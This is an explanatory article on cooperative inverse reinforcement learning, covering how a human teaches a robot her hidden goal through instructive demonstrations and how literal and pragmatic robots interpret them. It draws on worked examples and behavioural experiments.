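# The human as a strategic agent in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

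## What changes when the robot treats the human as a player and not as part of the environment?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a robot that works for a person's goal without knowing what that goal is. It treats the robot and the person as players in a game with a shared score. Only the person knows what earns points, and the robot has to work this out from what she does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), written at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the model, which many later papers call the assistance game. "Robot" here covers any autonomous system, with or without a body.

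Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) addresses value alignment, the problem of getting machines to pursue what people want. People are bad at stating their goals. In a textbook example that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt dumps the dirt and cleans it up again. A robot can instead learn the goal from a person's behaviour, but how well that works depends on what it assumes about her. CIRL drops the simplest assumption, which is that she behaves as she would if the robot were not there.

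### A robot in the kitchen

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) uses cooking as an example. A person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes). At each step, she and the robot can each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. The robot does not know which meal she wants, and she cannot tell it in words.

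A reward function assigns a number to what happens, in this case 1 if the right meal gets made and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The letter θ stands for whatever the robot does not know about the reward function, and in this kitchen the robot only doesn't know which meal is the right one. The robot's belief is its probability distribution over the possible values of θ, for example 50% sandwich and 50% soup before anyone has moved.

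The robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each meal by the probability that someone who wants that meal would act as she just did, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose she picks at random among the ingredients her meal needs. She then starts with bread half the time if she wants a sandwich and a third of the time if she wants soup. If the robot sees her take bread, its belief that she wants a sandwich rises from 50% to 60%. If it sees her take tomatoes, which only the soup needs, it can rule out the sandwich.

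This calculation depends on the probability of her action given her goal, and specifying that probability requires a theory of how people act.

### Learning a goal by watching

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the standard theory of how to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that achieves high reward. Usually many reward functions fit the behaviour, so an algorithm either needs a further rule for choosing one or keeps a belief over all of them, as in the kitchen example.

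According to Malik and colleagues, IRL implicitly assumes that the robot only watches and that the human acts as an expert would alone, without considering what the robot still has to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns a person wants coffee by watching her on an ordinary morning. The robot should not start wanting coffee for itself. The designer can easily prevent this by making the person's reward the robot's permanent objective, so that whatever the robot learns is information about that objective.

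The other, more fundamental flaw is that the algorithm expects the person to make coffee efficiently, which is a poor way to teach a robot that is watching. She would teach more by explaining the steps or showing where she keeps the spare supplies. The robot would learn more by asking what the button with the steam symbol does, or by making a bad cup of coffee under supervision. The algorithm can't account for any of this because none of it is efficient coffee-making.

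### The CIRL game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make room for it by turning the situation into a game between a human H and a robot R. The game has these parts:

- S, the set of states of the world (what is on the counter);
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot, which may differ;
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
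- Θ, the set of possible values of θ, and r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the shared reward, which depends on θ;
- P₀(s₀, θ), a prior distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose an action, receive the same reward, and see what the other did. The next state is drawn from T, and the step repeats. Both players try to maximize the expected value of the same discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯.

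If both play well in the kitchen example, a human who wants soup might start with tomatoes. In the same step, the robot, still uncertain which meal she wants, prepares meat because both meals need it. It then infers from the tomatoes that she wants soup, so it adds the bread while she prepares the second portion of tomatoes, and the soup is ready in two steps. If she had started with bread, the robot would have considered a sandwich more likely and might have added a second slice, which the soup doesn't need.

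Later versions of the game change the order of moves. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) lets the human see the robot's action before she chooses her own. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) has the human move first and the robot respond. It also lets θ change from round to round and lets the robot see the reward it has just earned. In the original game, the robot does not see the reward, and its policy uses only past states and actions.

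The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, though the definition requires neither. The human's reward depends on the robot's action, which depends on its belief, which depends on what it has seen her do. Each of her actions therefore affects her reward both directly, through the meal, and indirectly, through the robot's belief. The robot's reward depends on something it does not know. Better information leads it to better choices on average, so it has reason to watch her closely and sometimes to use a step to gather information.

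The human therefore teaches the robot only as a means to an end. Fisac and colleagues describe her as trying to improve the team's performance, and as informing the robot to the extent that this makes it a better helper. If the robot could never use a piece of knowledge, she has no reason to make an effort to convey it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) also considers a variant in which the payoff is the accuracy of the robot's guess, so her only task is to teach. In the standard game she has to weigh teaching against doing the task, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that plain expert demonstration is not always her best choice.

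### The human inside the environment

The idea of helping someone whose goal is hidden is older than CIRL. Fern and colleagues first presented a model of it in 2007 and gave the full account in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014). *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits both Fern's group and the group that introduced CIRL with introducing assistance games.

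The earlier model already contains much of CIRL. A person has a goal, such as cooking a dish or finding a folder on a computer. The assistant sees her actions but not her goal, and it tries to maximise reward from her point of view. Unlike CIRL, the earlier model treats her as part of the environment. Her policy π(a | s, g), the probability that she takes action a in state s when her goal is g, is a component of the model, like the laws that govern the kitchen. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for one agent that cannot see the whole state, which here includes her goal.

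The assistant updates its beliefs as in the bread example, making the new probability of each goal proportional to the old one times π(a | s, g). Before it has any data on a person, it assumes she is close to rational and calculates what would be good for her in a world without an assistant. It then revises π after each episode. Fern and colleagues tested this with people in two game-like computer environments, and the assistants substantially reduced the people's work, so treating the human as part of the environment is good enough for many purposes.

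In Fern and colleagues' model, the person's policy depends on the state and her goal, but not on the robot's belief. They describe her as "oblivious to the presence and beliefs of the assistant". If she wants soup and the robot wrongly concludes that she wants a sandwich, she acts exactly as she would if it had guessed correctly, at least until its mistake changes what is on the counter. A human modeled as a player can respond to the robot's wrong belief before the robot acts on it.

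Could the older assistant not simply learn that people teach? Partly. If she always starts her soup with tomatoes, the revised π will come to reflect it. But the assistant would take this for a fixed habit. It could not foresee that she will stop bothering once the robot knows her tastes, or that she would behave differently towards a robot that reads her differently. Malik and colleagues make the point by telling the kitchen story twice. While the human looks only at her recipe and the counter, the robot faces a POMDP. Once she plans for changes in the robot's belief, her behaviour depends on the robot's own plan, and the probabilities the robot was planning with move whenever the plan does. (A more elaborate reduction to a single-agent planning problem still exists.)

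The difference also matters for human control of the robot. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that if a robot treats the human's decision to switch it off as a chance event, unrelated to what is good for her, it never does better by waiting for that decision than by choosing the best option itself.

If the human's policy is fixed, a CIRL game turns back into a POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues used this reduction to train an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Their model of the human depends only on the state and θ, whereas the optimal pair of policies in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result may also depend on the robot's belief. The assistant still learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the human broke off one block, it inferred the right height and removed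 the other extra blocks. The height of the wall is part of the state, so a human with no model of the robot's belief will still react to it.

### Four roles

Researchers describe what each player assumes about the other using a sequence of roles, where each role responds to the one before. A best response is the policy that gives a player the highest payoff against a fixed policy of the other player. If U(H, R) is the payoff when the human follows policy H and the robot follows policy R, then BR(H) is the robot's best response to H when U(H, BR(H)) ≥ U(H, R) for every possible R.

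The *literal human* chooses good actions for her goal and ignores what the robot may learn from watching. The *literal robot* infers her goal on the assumption that she is literal, as standard IRL does. When it sees her take bread, it raises the probability that she wants a sandwich from 50% to 60%. The *pedagogic human* considers how each of her actions will change the literal robot's belief. If she wants soup, she starts with tomatoes, the only ingredient that would make that robot certain of her goal. The *pragmatic robot* assumes that the human is pedagogic. When it sees her take bread, it infers that she would have taken tomatoes if she wanted soup, so it raises the probability of a sandwich to 100%.

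Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, number the levels in a single sequence that includes both humans and robots, while Milli and Dragan number humans and robots separately. As a result, "R1" means the literal robot in the first paper and the pragmatic robot in the second.

| Role | Responds to | Milli and Dragan | Lazarski and Fernández Fisac |
|---|---|---|---|
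| Literal human | nobody | H0 | H0, "solipsistic" |
| Literal robot | literal human | R0 | R1, "naïve" |
| Pedagogic human | literal robot | H1 | H2 |
| Pragmatic robot | pedagogic human | R1, "pedagogic robot" | R3 |

In principle, the human and the robot could reason about each other's reasoning at ever higher levels. Fisac and colleagues look for a point at which the human's way of choosing actions and the robot's way of interpreting them already fit each other, instead of working through the levels one at a time. Milli and Dragan also avoid asking too much of the human. Their robots give best responses, but their pedagogic human only has to do at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does.

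The roles of teacher and learner have precedents in the psychology of teaching. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) gives the example of someone who wants to convey the idea of even numbers. The series 2, 4, 6 conveys it, while 2, 2, 2 is correct but nearly useless. A learner who knows that the teacher is trying to help can infer even more from 2, 4, 6.

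### Noise, and the word "strategic"

Real people also slip. Most of this work therefore uses a noisily rational (or Boltzmann-rational) human, who chooses better actions more often but not always:

π(a | s; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a; θ))

An action's value, Q, is the total reward the human can expect if she takes it. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly she favors actions with higher value. If two actions differ in value by 1, she picks between them at random when β = 0, picks the better one 73% of the time when β = 1, and picks it more than 99% of the time when β = 5. The formula applies to both kinds of human. For the literal human, Q is the value of acting alone, while for the pedagogic human it includes what the robot will do in response, so it also depends on the robot's belief.

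A higher β means a more rational human in Fisac and colleagues and in Malik and colleagues. The off-switch paper and *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) put β in the denominator, so a higher β means a less rational human. Their β is a noise level, τ = 1/β in Fisac's and Malik's notation, which is zero for a perfectly rational human and large for a random one.

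The formula is convenient, but it makes the generous assumption that people rarely make serious mistakes and that their errors are random. Ho and Griffiths note that psychologists since the 1970s have documented systematic errors, which random noise does not capture.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the pedagogic human's choice strategic. She is strategic only in that she anticipates what the robot will infer, and she has no opponent. Economists worry about incentives between an employer and an employee because each has their own desires. The robot in a CIRL game, however, has no objective except the human's reward, and any misalignment comes from what the robot does not know.

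Coordination can be hard even when the players share a goal. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point out that the players start without a common language and must use the same actions both to signal and to earn the reward. In the kitchen, starting with meat could signal soup and starting with bread could signal a sandwich, if both players knew the code. Two players with different codes would misread each other even if they wanted the same meal.

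She also has to know what the robot currently believes. In theory, the common prior lets her work this out, since she can start from the same P₀ and repeat the robot's calculation. Fisac and colleagues concede that a real person cannot see the robot's belief. They assume that she estimates it from the robot's behaviour and count her errors as part of the noise.

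## Why would a person who wants the robot's help not simply demonstrate the best action?

Someone who wants a robot to learn her goal can sometimes do better than simply pursuing that goal as well as she can while the robot watches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a small example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot sees what she made, and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

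The robot does not know how much she values paperclips relative to staples. Her preference is represented by θ, a number between 0 and 1. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. At the start, the robot considers all values of θ equally likely.

The example is an apprenticeship game, a CIRL game with two phases. In the learning phase the human and the robot take turns, and in the deployment phase the robot works alone. In this example, each phase is a single move.

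### Staples and paperclips

A literal human chooses whatever is worth most on her own turn. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), two paperclips are worth 2θ, and one of each is always worth 1. So she makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At 0.5 all three options are worth the same, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have her make one of each.

A literal robot that sees two staples concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It expects 90 staples to be worth 67.5 and 50 of each to be worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if it sees two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly 0.5. Ninety items of either kind would then be worth only 45, so it makes 50 of each.

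If she can foresee these replies, she is in effect choosing between three totals:

| She makes | The robot adds | Total value | Total value at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| one of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

If θ = 0.49, she likes staples very slightly better. Counting only her own turn, her best choice is to make two staples, which are worth 1.02 to her, while one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 from the robot's work.

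The same comparison works for any θ. Making one of each beats making two staples when 51 is more than 92(1 − θ), which means θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. It beats making two paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. She should make one of each whenever θ is between these two values, whereas the literal human does so only when θ is 0.5.

Signalling by making one of each reduces the value of her own two items, and the thresholds reflect that loss. She would like the robot to make 50 of each whenever θ lies between 4/9 and 5/9, which is very slightly wider than the range in which she makes one of each. Near the ends of the wider range, the robot's better choice would gain her less than she would lose on her own two items, so she makes two of a kind and accepts the robot's response.

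When she behaves this way, the robot's beliefs change but its best replies do not. If she makes two staples, the robot now infers that θ is below 41/92, with an average of 0.22. Its best reply is still 90 staples, which have an expected worth of about 70, compared with 50 for making 50 of each. If she makes one of each, θ could be anywhere in the middle range, which still has an average of 0.5, so the best reply is still 50 of each. Each player's policy is therefore a best response to the other's, and the pair is an equilibrium. In this game, a robot built for a literal human also responds optimally to a pedagogic one, though in other games it would have to interpret her differently.

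The middle range covers only 11% of the possible values of θ, and averaged over all values, her signalling raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3. Still, the example shows that a person who wants the robot's help can do better by signalling than by simply demonstrating the best action.

### What the example shows about inverse reinforcement learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the principle in two theorems. Theorem 2 concerns the deployment phase, when the robot is on its own. Its best policy is then the one that earns most for the average θ under its belief. It will learn nothing more, so it has no reason to experiment. When the reward is a weighted sum with weights given by θ, as it is here, the expected reward of a plan is simply its reward at the average θ. (The paper illustrates this with a different human, who makes one of each whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3. If that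 human makes two staples, the robot should act as though θ were 1/6.)

For a robot whose human really is literal, the right method is therefore to use IRL and then act on the average.

Theorem 3 states that in some apprenticeship games, the literal human's policy πᴱ is not the human's best response to a robot that best responds to πᴱ. In symbols, BR(BR(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ, and the office-supply game is the proof. A person who knows that the robot uses IRL can therefore have a good reason not to give the expert demonstrations that IRL assumes.

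Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users of such systems to give demonstrations that help the robot learn fast, even if those demonstrations earn less reward. Designers who assume otherwise risk a familiar kind of software failure, in which users do something the program did not allow for.

Theorem 3 allows plain demonstration to be a best response in some games, and Hadfield-Menell (2021) constructs one in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. The human's two possible goals differ only in whether she likes or dislikes lava. She demonstrates a route in a place where her actions don't affect the amount of lava, and the robot must later choose between an area with lava and one without. Several routes are equally good for her. If the robot infers nothing from which one she takes, she cannot influence its later choice, so she may as well pick one at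 random. That pair of policies is an equilibrium, but the robot has to guess whether she likes lava.

The person and the robot would do better with a code in which one good route means that she likes lava and another means that she doesn't. She would lose nothing by signalling this way, since both routes are equally good, and the robot would always choose correctly, provided that both used the same code. How much she gains by departing from plain demonstration therefore depends on how the robot interprets what she does. In the office game, the robot can easily interpret her choice, because making one of each already suggests to a literal robot that she wants both.

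### Computing an instructive demonstration

The office game is small enough to compare every policy, but larger problems need a shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive one for rewards that are weighted sums of features. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as closeness to a particular spot on a map, and θ is now a list with one weight for each feature. Adding up each feature along a path τ gives the path's feature counts φ(τ). Multiplying each count by its weight and adding the results gives the path's reward, φ(τ)ᵀθ.

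Two policies with the same average feature counts earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. A literal robot can therefore do well by reproducing the feature counts that it saw in the demonstration. The human can exploit this by choosing a path whose counts are the ones she wants the robot to reproduce. The rule is to pick the path τ that maximizes

φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ_θ denotes the feature counts the robot would expect, on average, from someone whose true weights are θ. The first term is the reward the demonstration earns. The second penalizes the squared difference, for each feature, between those expected counts and the counts the robot sees. The number η sets how much teaching matters relative to doing the task. With η = 0, the rule produces an ordinary expert demonstration.

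An expert's path can be a poor match because the robot expects some noise, and so expects a spread of different paths. Suppose a map has two good spots, worth 1 and 0.9 per step, and the human has ten steps, ignoring the time it takes to walk between the spots. A noisy person might average 5.5 steps at the better spot and 4.5 at the other. An expert spends all ten at the better spot and earns 10, but her squared mismatch is 40.5. With η = 0.1, her score is 10 − 0.1 × 40.5 = 5.95. Spending six steps at the better spot and four at the other earns 9.6 with a squared mismatch of only 0.5, for a higher score of 9.55. This second path also shows the robot that both spots are good.

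The squared mismatch is a substitute for regret, the reward lost because the robot acts on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. The human cares about regret, but calculating it for every candidate path would take too much computing time.

### The grid experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule with simulated humans on a grid. For the first half of the time, the human steers the robot from the middle of the map while the robot learns. The robot then restarts from a random position and acts alone. Each feature measures closeness to a fixed point that both players know, and each feature's weight is a random number between −1 and 1. The robot learns using maximum-entropy IRL, a standard algorithm that models the demonstrator as noisily rational.

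In one sample map with two areas of high reward, the literal human goes straight to the better area and stays there, so the robot learns little except where the best place is. The instructive human visits both areas, and the robot's estimate of the rewards is much closer to the true map.

The full experiment used 500 random sets of weights, on maps with either 3 or 10 features, and tested both kinds of demonstration on each set. It measured the robot's regret, the difference between the paths that the estimated and the true weights would produce, and the distance between the estimated and the true rewards. Hadfield-Menell reports the averages:

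| Measure (lower is better) | 3 features, literal | 3 features, instructive | 10 features, literal | 10 features, instructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Difference between paths | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

The instructive demonstrations were better on every measure, and the gains were much larger than in the office game. With three features, they removed almost all of the regret. With ten, the human has more to convey in a single path and the advantage is smaller, but regret still fell by almost three quarters, even though the estimated rewards moved only slightly closer to the true ones. The robot evidently does not need an accurate estimate of everything the human values to act much better.

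A follow-up experiment varied β, the coefficient in the robot's model of the human that sets how rational it expects her to be. If β is zero, the robot assumes she moves at random and learns nothing from her path. If β is very large, it expects a perfect path, but many sets of weights share the same perfect path, so she can't show the robot which set is hers. The literal human in the office game has a similar problem, since she makes two staples whether θ is 0.1 or 0.49. Regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderately noisy human, because tolerating some imperfect behaviour lets her convey more about her weights.

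That result concerns the noise the robot expects, but the noise in her actual behaviour matters too, and she has some control over it. Hadfield-Menell considers a person who tells a robot which action she prefers in a series of situations. The robot learns θ faster when she answers more carefully, but care takes attention and effort. So she can sometimes inform the robot just by paying more attention.

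The grid experiment shows how much teaching can help, but its simulated human had advantages that real people lack. She knew her own weights as exact numbers and knew which algorithm the robot was running.

### Do people teach when they demonstrate?

Psychologists were testing this on people at about the same time. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people performing a task with people showing someone else how to do it.

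Their model of showing is a version of the pedagogic human. She chooses paths according to how strongly they point to the true goal for an observer who, like the literal robot, assumes that she is simply doing the task:

P(path | goal) ∝ P(observer infers goal | path)^α

When α is 0, she picks among the paths at random, and as α grows she settles on the most informative one. The formula gives no weight to the reward her own path earns.

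In the first experiment, 59 people recruited online moved around a small grid with three possible goals. They first had to find the reward without being told where it was. After that, everyone knew its location on every trial. The "do" group earned a bonus for each correct goal they reached. The "show" group read the instruction "Show your partner that the reward is at location X", and their bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

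Participants could reach one of the goals by two equally short routes, right and then up or up and then right. Going right first also fits someone heading for the goal in the lower right corner, so going up first reveals the intended goal earlier. On the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people in the show group took the more revealing route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 in the do group. They did this even though arriving at the goal would have identified it.

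When the goal was in the lower right corner, the show group also swerved more often, which the model did not predict. They changed direction more than once on an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 for the other group. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants were trying to signal that they were heading directly for the corner. The researchers tested this pattern only after noticing it in the paths, so it is weaker evidence than the predicted difference, but it suggests that people have ways of signalling that the model leaves out.

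### Teaching which tiles are safe

The second experiment comes closer to an apprenticeship game. Another 58 people moved across a grid of tiles to a yellow goal. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants first played a pair of rounds for each reward function. In the first round they discovered which colours were safe, and in the second they used that knowledge on a new grid without feedback. This taught them what kind of task a learner would face.

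Ho and colleagues then told both groups which colours were safe and paid them for the points they earned. They told the show group that another person would learn from watching their moves and apply the lesson to a different grid, and that this learner's points would count towards the demonstrator's bonus. A demonstrator in this group was therefore working for the sum of her own reward and the learner's, just as the human does in the office game.

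The do group took efficient routes. People in the show group wandered, but in informative ways:

- They visited a greater variety of safe colours.
- Once they had reached a coloured tile, they spent 87% of their later moves on coloured tiles, against 82% in the do group, even where white tiles were available.
- They returned to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times on average, against 0.10, often going back and forth where two safe colours met.

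A person who just wants to reach the goal has no reason to step back and forth between an orange and a purple tile, so an observer who sees her do it can be fairly sure that both colours are safe. Random wandering could also produce longer paths, so Ho and colleagues compared the pedagogic model with a model of ordinary planning. The pedagogic model fitted the show group better, even when they allowed the ordinary planner to be much noisier.

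They also gave the paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which recovered the true rewards better from the show group's paths than from the do group's. Real people's teaching can therefore help a literal robot, as the grid simulations suggested. Milli and Dragan later used the same data to compare robots with different assumptions about people.

Ho's experiment shows that people will go out of their way to teach when they lose no points by doing so. The two groups won about the same number of points, because a detour over safe tiles only took extra time. In the office game at θ = 0.49, however, the human has to accept a worse result on her own turn to inform the robot. The experiment doesn't test this part of the CIRL argument, so it doesn't show how much reward people would give up to teach.

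A later paper, *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), models that trade-off. It distinguishes instrumental goals, which concern the world, from belief-directed goals, which concern what an observer comes to think. A father who shows his daughter how to tie her shoes wants the shoes tied and also wants her to learn, and he has to balance the two when they conflict. His situation is closer to that of the human in a CIRL game, although the human there teaches only as a means to an end.

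### Later evidence, and real robots

Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in a different task. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, they asked 151 people to make example necklaces that taught patterns of beads, which learners would have to recombine in new necklaces. The teachers' examples were simpler than necklaces picked at random from all those containing the patterns. A model of a teacher who avoids examples with many other interpretations reproduced this preference. A second experiment, with 295 people, found that the simplicity was beneficial.

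The learners in these studies were people, or the participants believed that they were, but there is evidence that people also adapt their teaching for robots. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies in which people taught robots, and found that teachers change their demonstrations, exaggerate their actions and adjust their timing. The review is preliminary and draws on a single reference list. In three of the studies, people adjusted their teaching in response to the robot's scripted movements, gaze and responsiveness, even though the robot was not learning and their effort had no effect on what it did later.

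This supports the CIRL picture of the human in that people do respond to what they think the robot has learned, as a pedagogic human should. It also exposes a weakness in that picture, because people judge what the robot has learned from its behavior, which can mislead them completely. Dallas and colleagues also report that when a robot updates only once, after the teaching session, teachers cannot see what it has learned, so their demonstrations are less varied and the robot learns less from them. A person may therefore be willing to give an instructive demonstration but not know which one the robot needs.

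## How should a robot interpret actions that were chosen to inform it?

A robot that watches someone teach has to decide how much to infer from her actions. Milli and Dragan illustrate the problem with a robot that knows walking on pavement is always fine but must learn whether walking on grass is too. The robot watches a person walk to her goal, and she can choose between two equally good routes, one over grass and one over pavement.

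If grass is off limits, the human takes the pavement. If grass is fine, a literal human takes each route half the time, since both serve her equally well. A pedagogic human always takes the grass, because only that route can show the robot that grass is fine.

### Two readings of a walk on the pavement

If she walks on the grass, the literal and the pragmatic robot both conclude that grass is fine. They disagree when she takes the pavement. Suppose each robot starts with even odds. Bayes' rule gives

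P(off limits | pavement) = ½ × P(pavement | off limits) / [½ × P(pavement | off limits) + ½ × P(pavement | fine)]

Both robots expect her to take the pavement for certain if grass is off limits. If grass is fine, the literal robot expects pavement with probability ½ and the pragmatic robot with probability 0:

- literal robot: (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × ½) = 2/3
- pragmatic robot: (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

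The pragmatic robot learns more from the same walk because it also considers the route she did not take. (Its certainty is a mistake if she is in fact literal and just happened to choose the pavement.)

The literal robot's belief in the true goal cannot rise above 2/3 by assuming that she is more rational, because a perfectly rational literal human would still choose between the two routes at random. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove a general version of this. Suppose that k actions tie for best under her true goal, and that all of them are also among the m actions that tie for best under some other goal. The robot starts with belief b in the true goal and b′ in the other. When she takes one of the k actions, the literal robot's belief in the true goal approaches a ceiling of m·b / (m·b + k·b′) as her rationality grows. With k = 1, m = 2 and even odds, that ceiling is 2/3.

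If the robot starts with less than a 1/3 belief in the true goal, the ceiling is below one half, and the human may be unable to correct a literal robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with an example in which a human and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, the human adds the third, and the robot adds the last. Shape A needs both added blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

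Suppose the human wants shape A, but the robot is 90% sure she wants B. If she puts her block on top, the robot concludes that she wants B and completes it by adding the side block. If she puts her block at the side, which suits both shapes, the robot raises its probability that she wants A to only 18%, so it completes B by putting the last block on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible, in the narrow sense that nothing she can do in that step gets her the shape she wants. The pragmatic robot reasons that she would have put her block on top if she wanted B, so when she puts it at the side, the robot infers that she wants A and completes A.

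A literal robot that is 90% sure a human wants B will usually finish B even if she doesn't put her block on top. According to Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a human who wants B still chooses the top because the robot occasionally slips, and slips are less likely after a block on top. The benefit can be tiny. Suppose each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. Choosing the top gains her 0.2 points on average if she expects a fairly erratic robot (a rationality coefficient of 1), but only about 0.003 if she expects a more reliable one (a coefficient of 5). A perfectly rational human would still act on that difference, but a real person might well not, and the pragmatic robot would then treat her choice as a signal she didn't intend.

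### What speakers mean and what teachers show

The idea of a pragmatic robot comes from the study of language. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that listeners assume a speaker is trying to be helpful and use that assumption to infer what she meant from her words. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) describes the rational speech act model, which expresses this reasoning in probabilities.

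Their example has three faces: one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses, and one with neither. A speaker can say either "my friend has a hat" or "my friend has glasses", and she says "glasses". Her statement is true of two faces, so a literal listener gives each a 50% probability. But a speaker whose friend had both would have done better to say "hat", which fits only one face. A pragmatic listener therefore favours the face with only glasses, and people who play this game tend to do the same. Saying "glasses" corresponds to walking on the pavement, and saying "hat" to walking on the grass.

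The listener should be surer when speakers more reliably pick the more informative sentence. In the simplest version of the model, a speaker picks each sentence in proportion to the probability that a literal listener would then give to the right face. The pragmatic listener is then 75% sure. If speakers raise those probabilities to the fourth power before choosing, they pick the more informative sentence much more consistently, and the listener is 94% sure. The grass robot reached 100% only because its pedagogic human always takes the more informative route.

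Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, apply the same idea to teaching by example. A teacher has a hypothesis h in mind and picks an example d to show a learner:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

The teacher favours examples that lead the learner to the right hypothesis, and α sets how strongly. The learner uses Bayes' rule, taking into account how the teacher chooses examples. Each formula depends on the result of the other, which looks like the start of an endless regress, with teacher and learner each reasoning about the other's reasoning.

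The rounds of reasoning need not go on forever, as the grass example shows with α = 1. The literal robot gives "fine" a probability of 1/3 after a walk on the pavement and 1 after a walk on the grass. If grass is fine, a teacher who chooses in proportion to these numbers takes the pavement a quarter of the time. A learner who expects that, and sees her on the pavement, is 4/5 sure that grass is off limits. Another round raises this to 6/7, the next to 8/9, and so on towards 1. At 1, a further round changes nothing, which makes it a fixed point. There, the rule for teaching and the rule for interpreting each follow from the other, so nobody has to count how many levels of reasoning separate them.

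Shafto and colleagues stress that their equations describe the result of the reasoning, and that people may reach that result without explicit recursion. That matters because people seem to be poor at it. Goodman and Frank report that participants in several language games performed at chance when the right answer needed more levels of recursion than the glasses example does, although a later study found deeper reasoning in about 15% of people.

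Shafto and colleagues tested their model with a guessing game. Eighteen students saw rectangles on a board and marked points, inside or outside, to help a learner work out where each rectangle was. The model predicts that teachers will mark opposite corners, or points just beyond the edge. After adjustment for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners, and 97% of the outside points were in the band nearest the rectangle. Other students played the learner. When they believed a teacher had chosen the points, they drew rectangles with the points near the corners, as the model predicts.

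A recent experiment does the same with objects. Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, asked 60 people to put identical-looking keys on trays in a small maze so that someone else could tell which door each key opened. Another 50 people then looked at the most common arrangements and rated which key opened which door. In one maze, the key lay on a central tray, equally far from both doors. These raters leaned towards door 2, apparently because they expected a helpful person to put a key to door 1 on a tray on the left.

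A pragmatic model predicted the placements far better than a model of people who put keys wherever is convenient (a correlation of 0.95 against 0.32). For the ratings, the pragmatic model was only slightly better than the literal model (0.95 against 0.91). Ying and colleagues also chose each model's settings to fit the data. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people arrange things to inform others, but weaker evidence that an observer needs pragmatic reasoning to understand them.

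### When the person wants a meal and not a pupil

The teachers in these studies mainly want the learner to believe the right thing, even if the belief doesn't affect what the learner does next, whereas the human in a CIRL game teaches only to get the task done.

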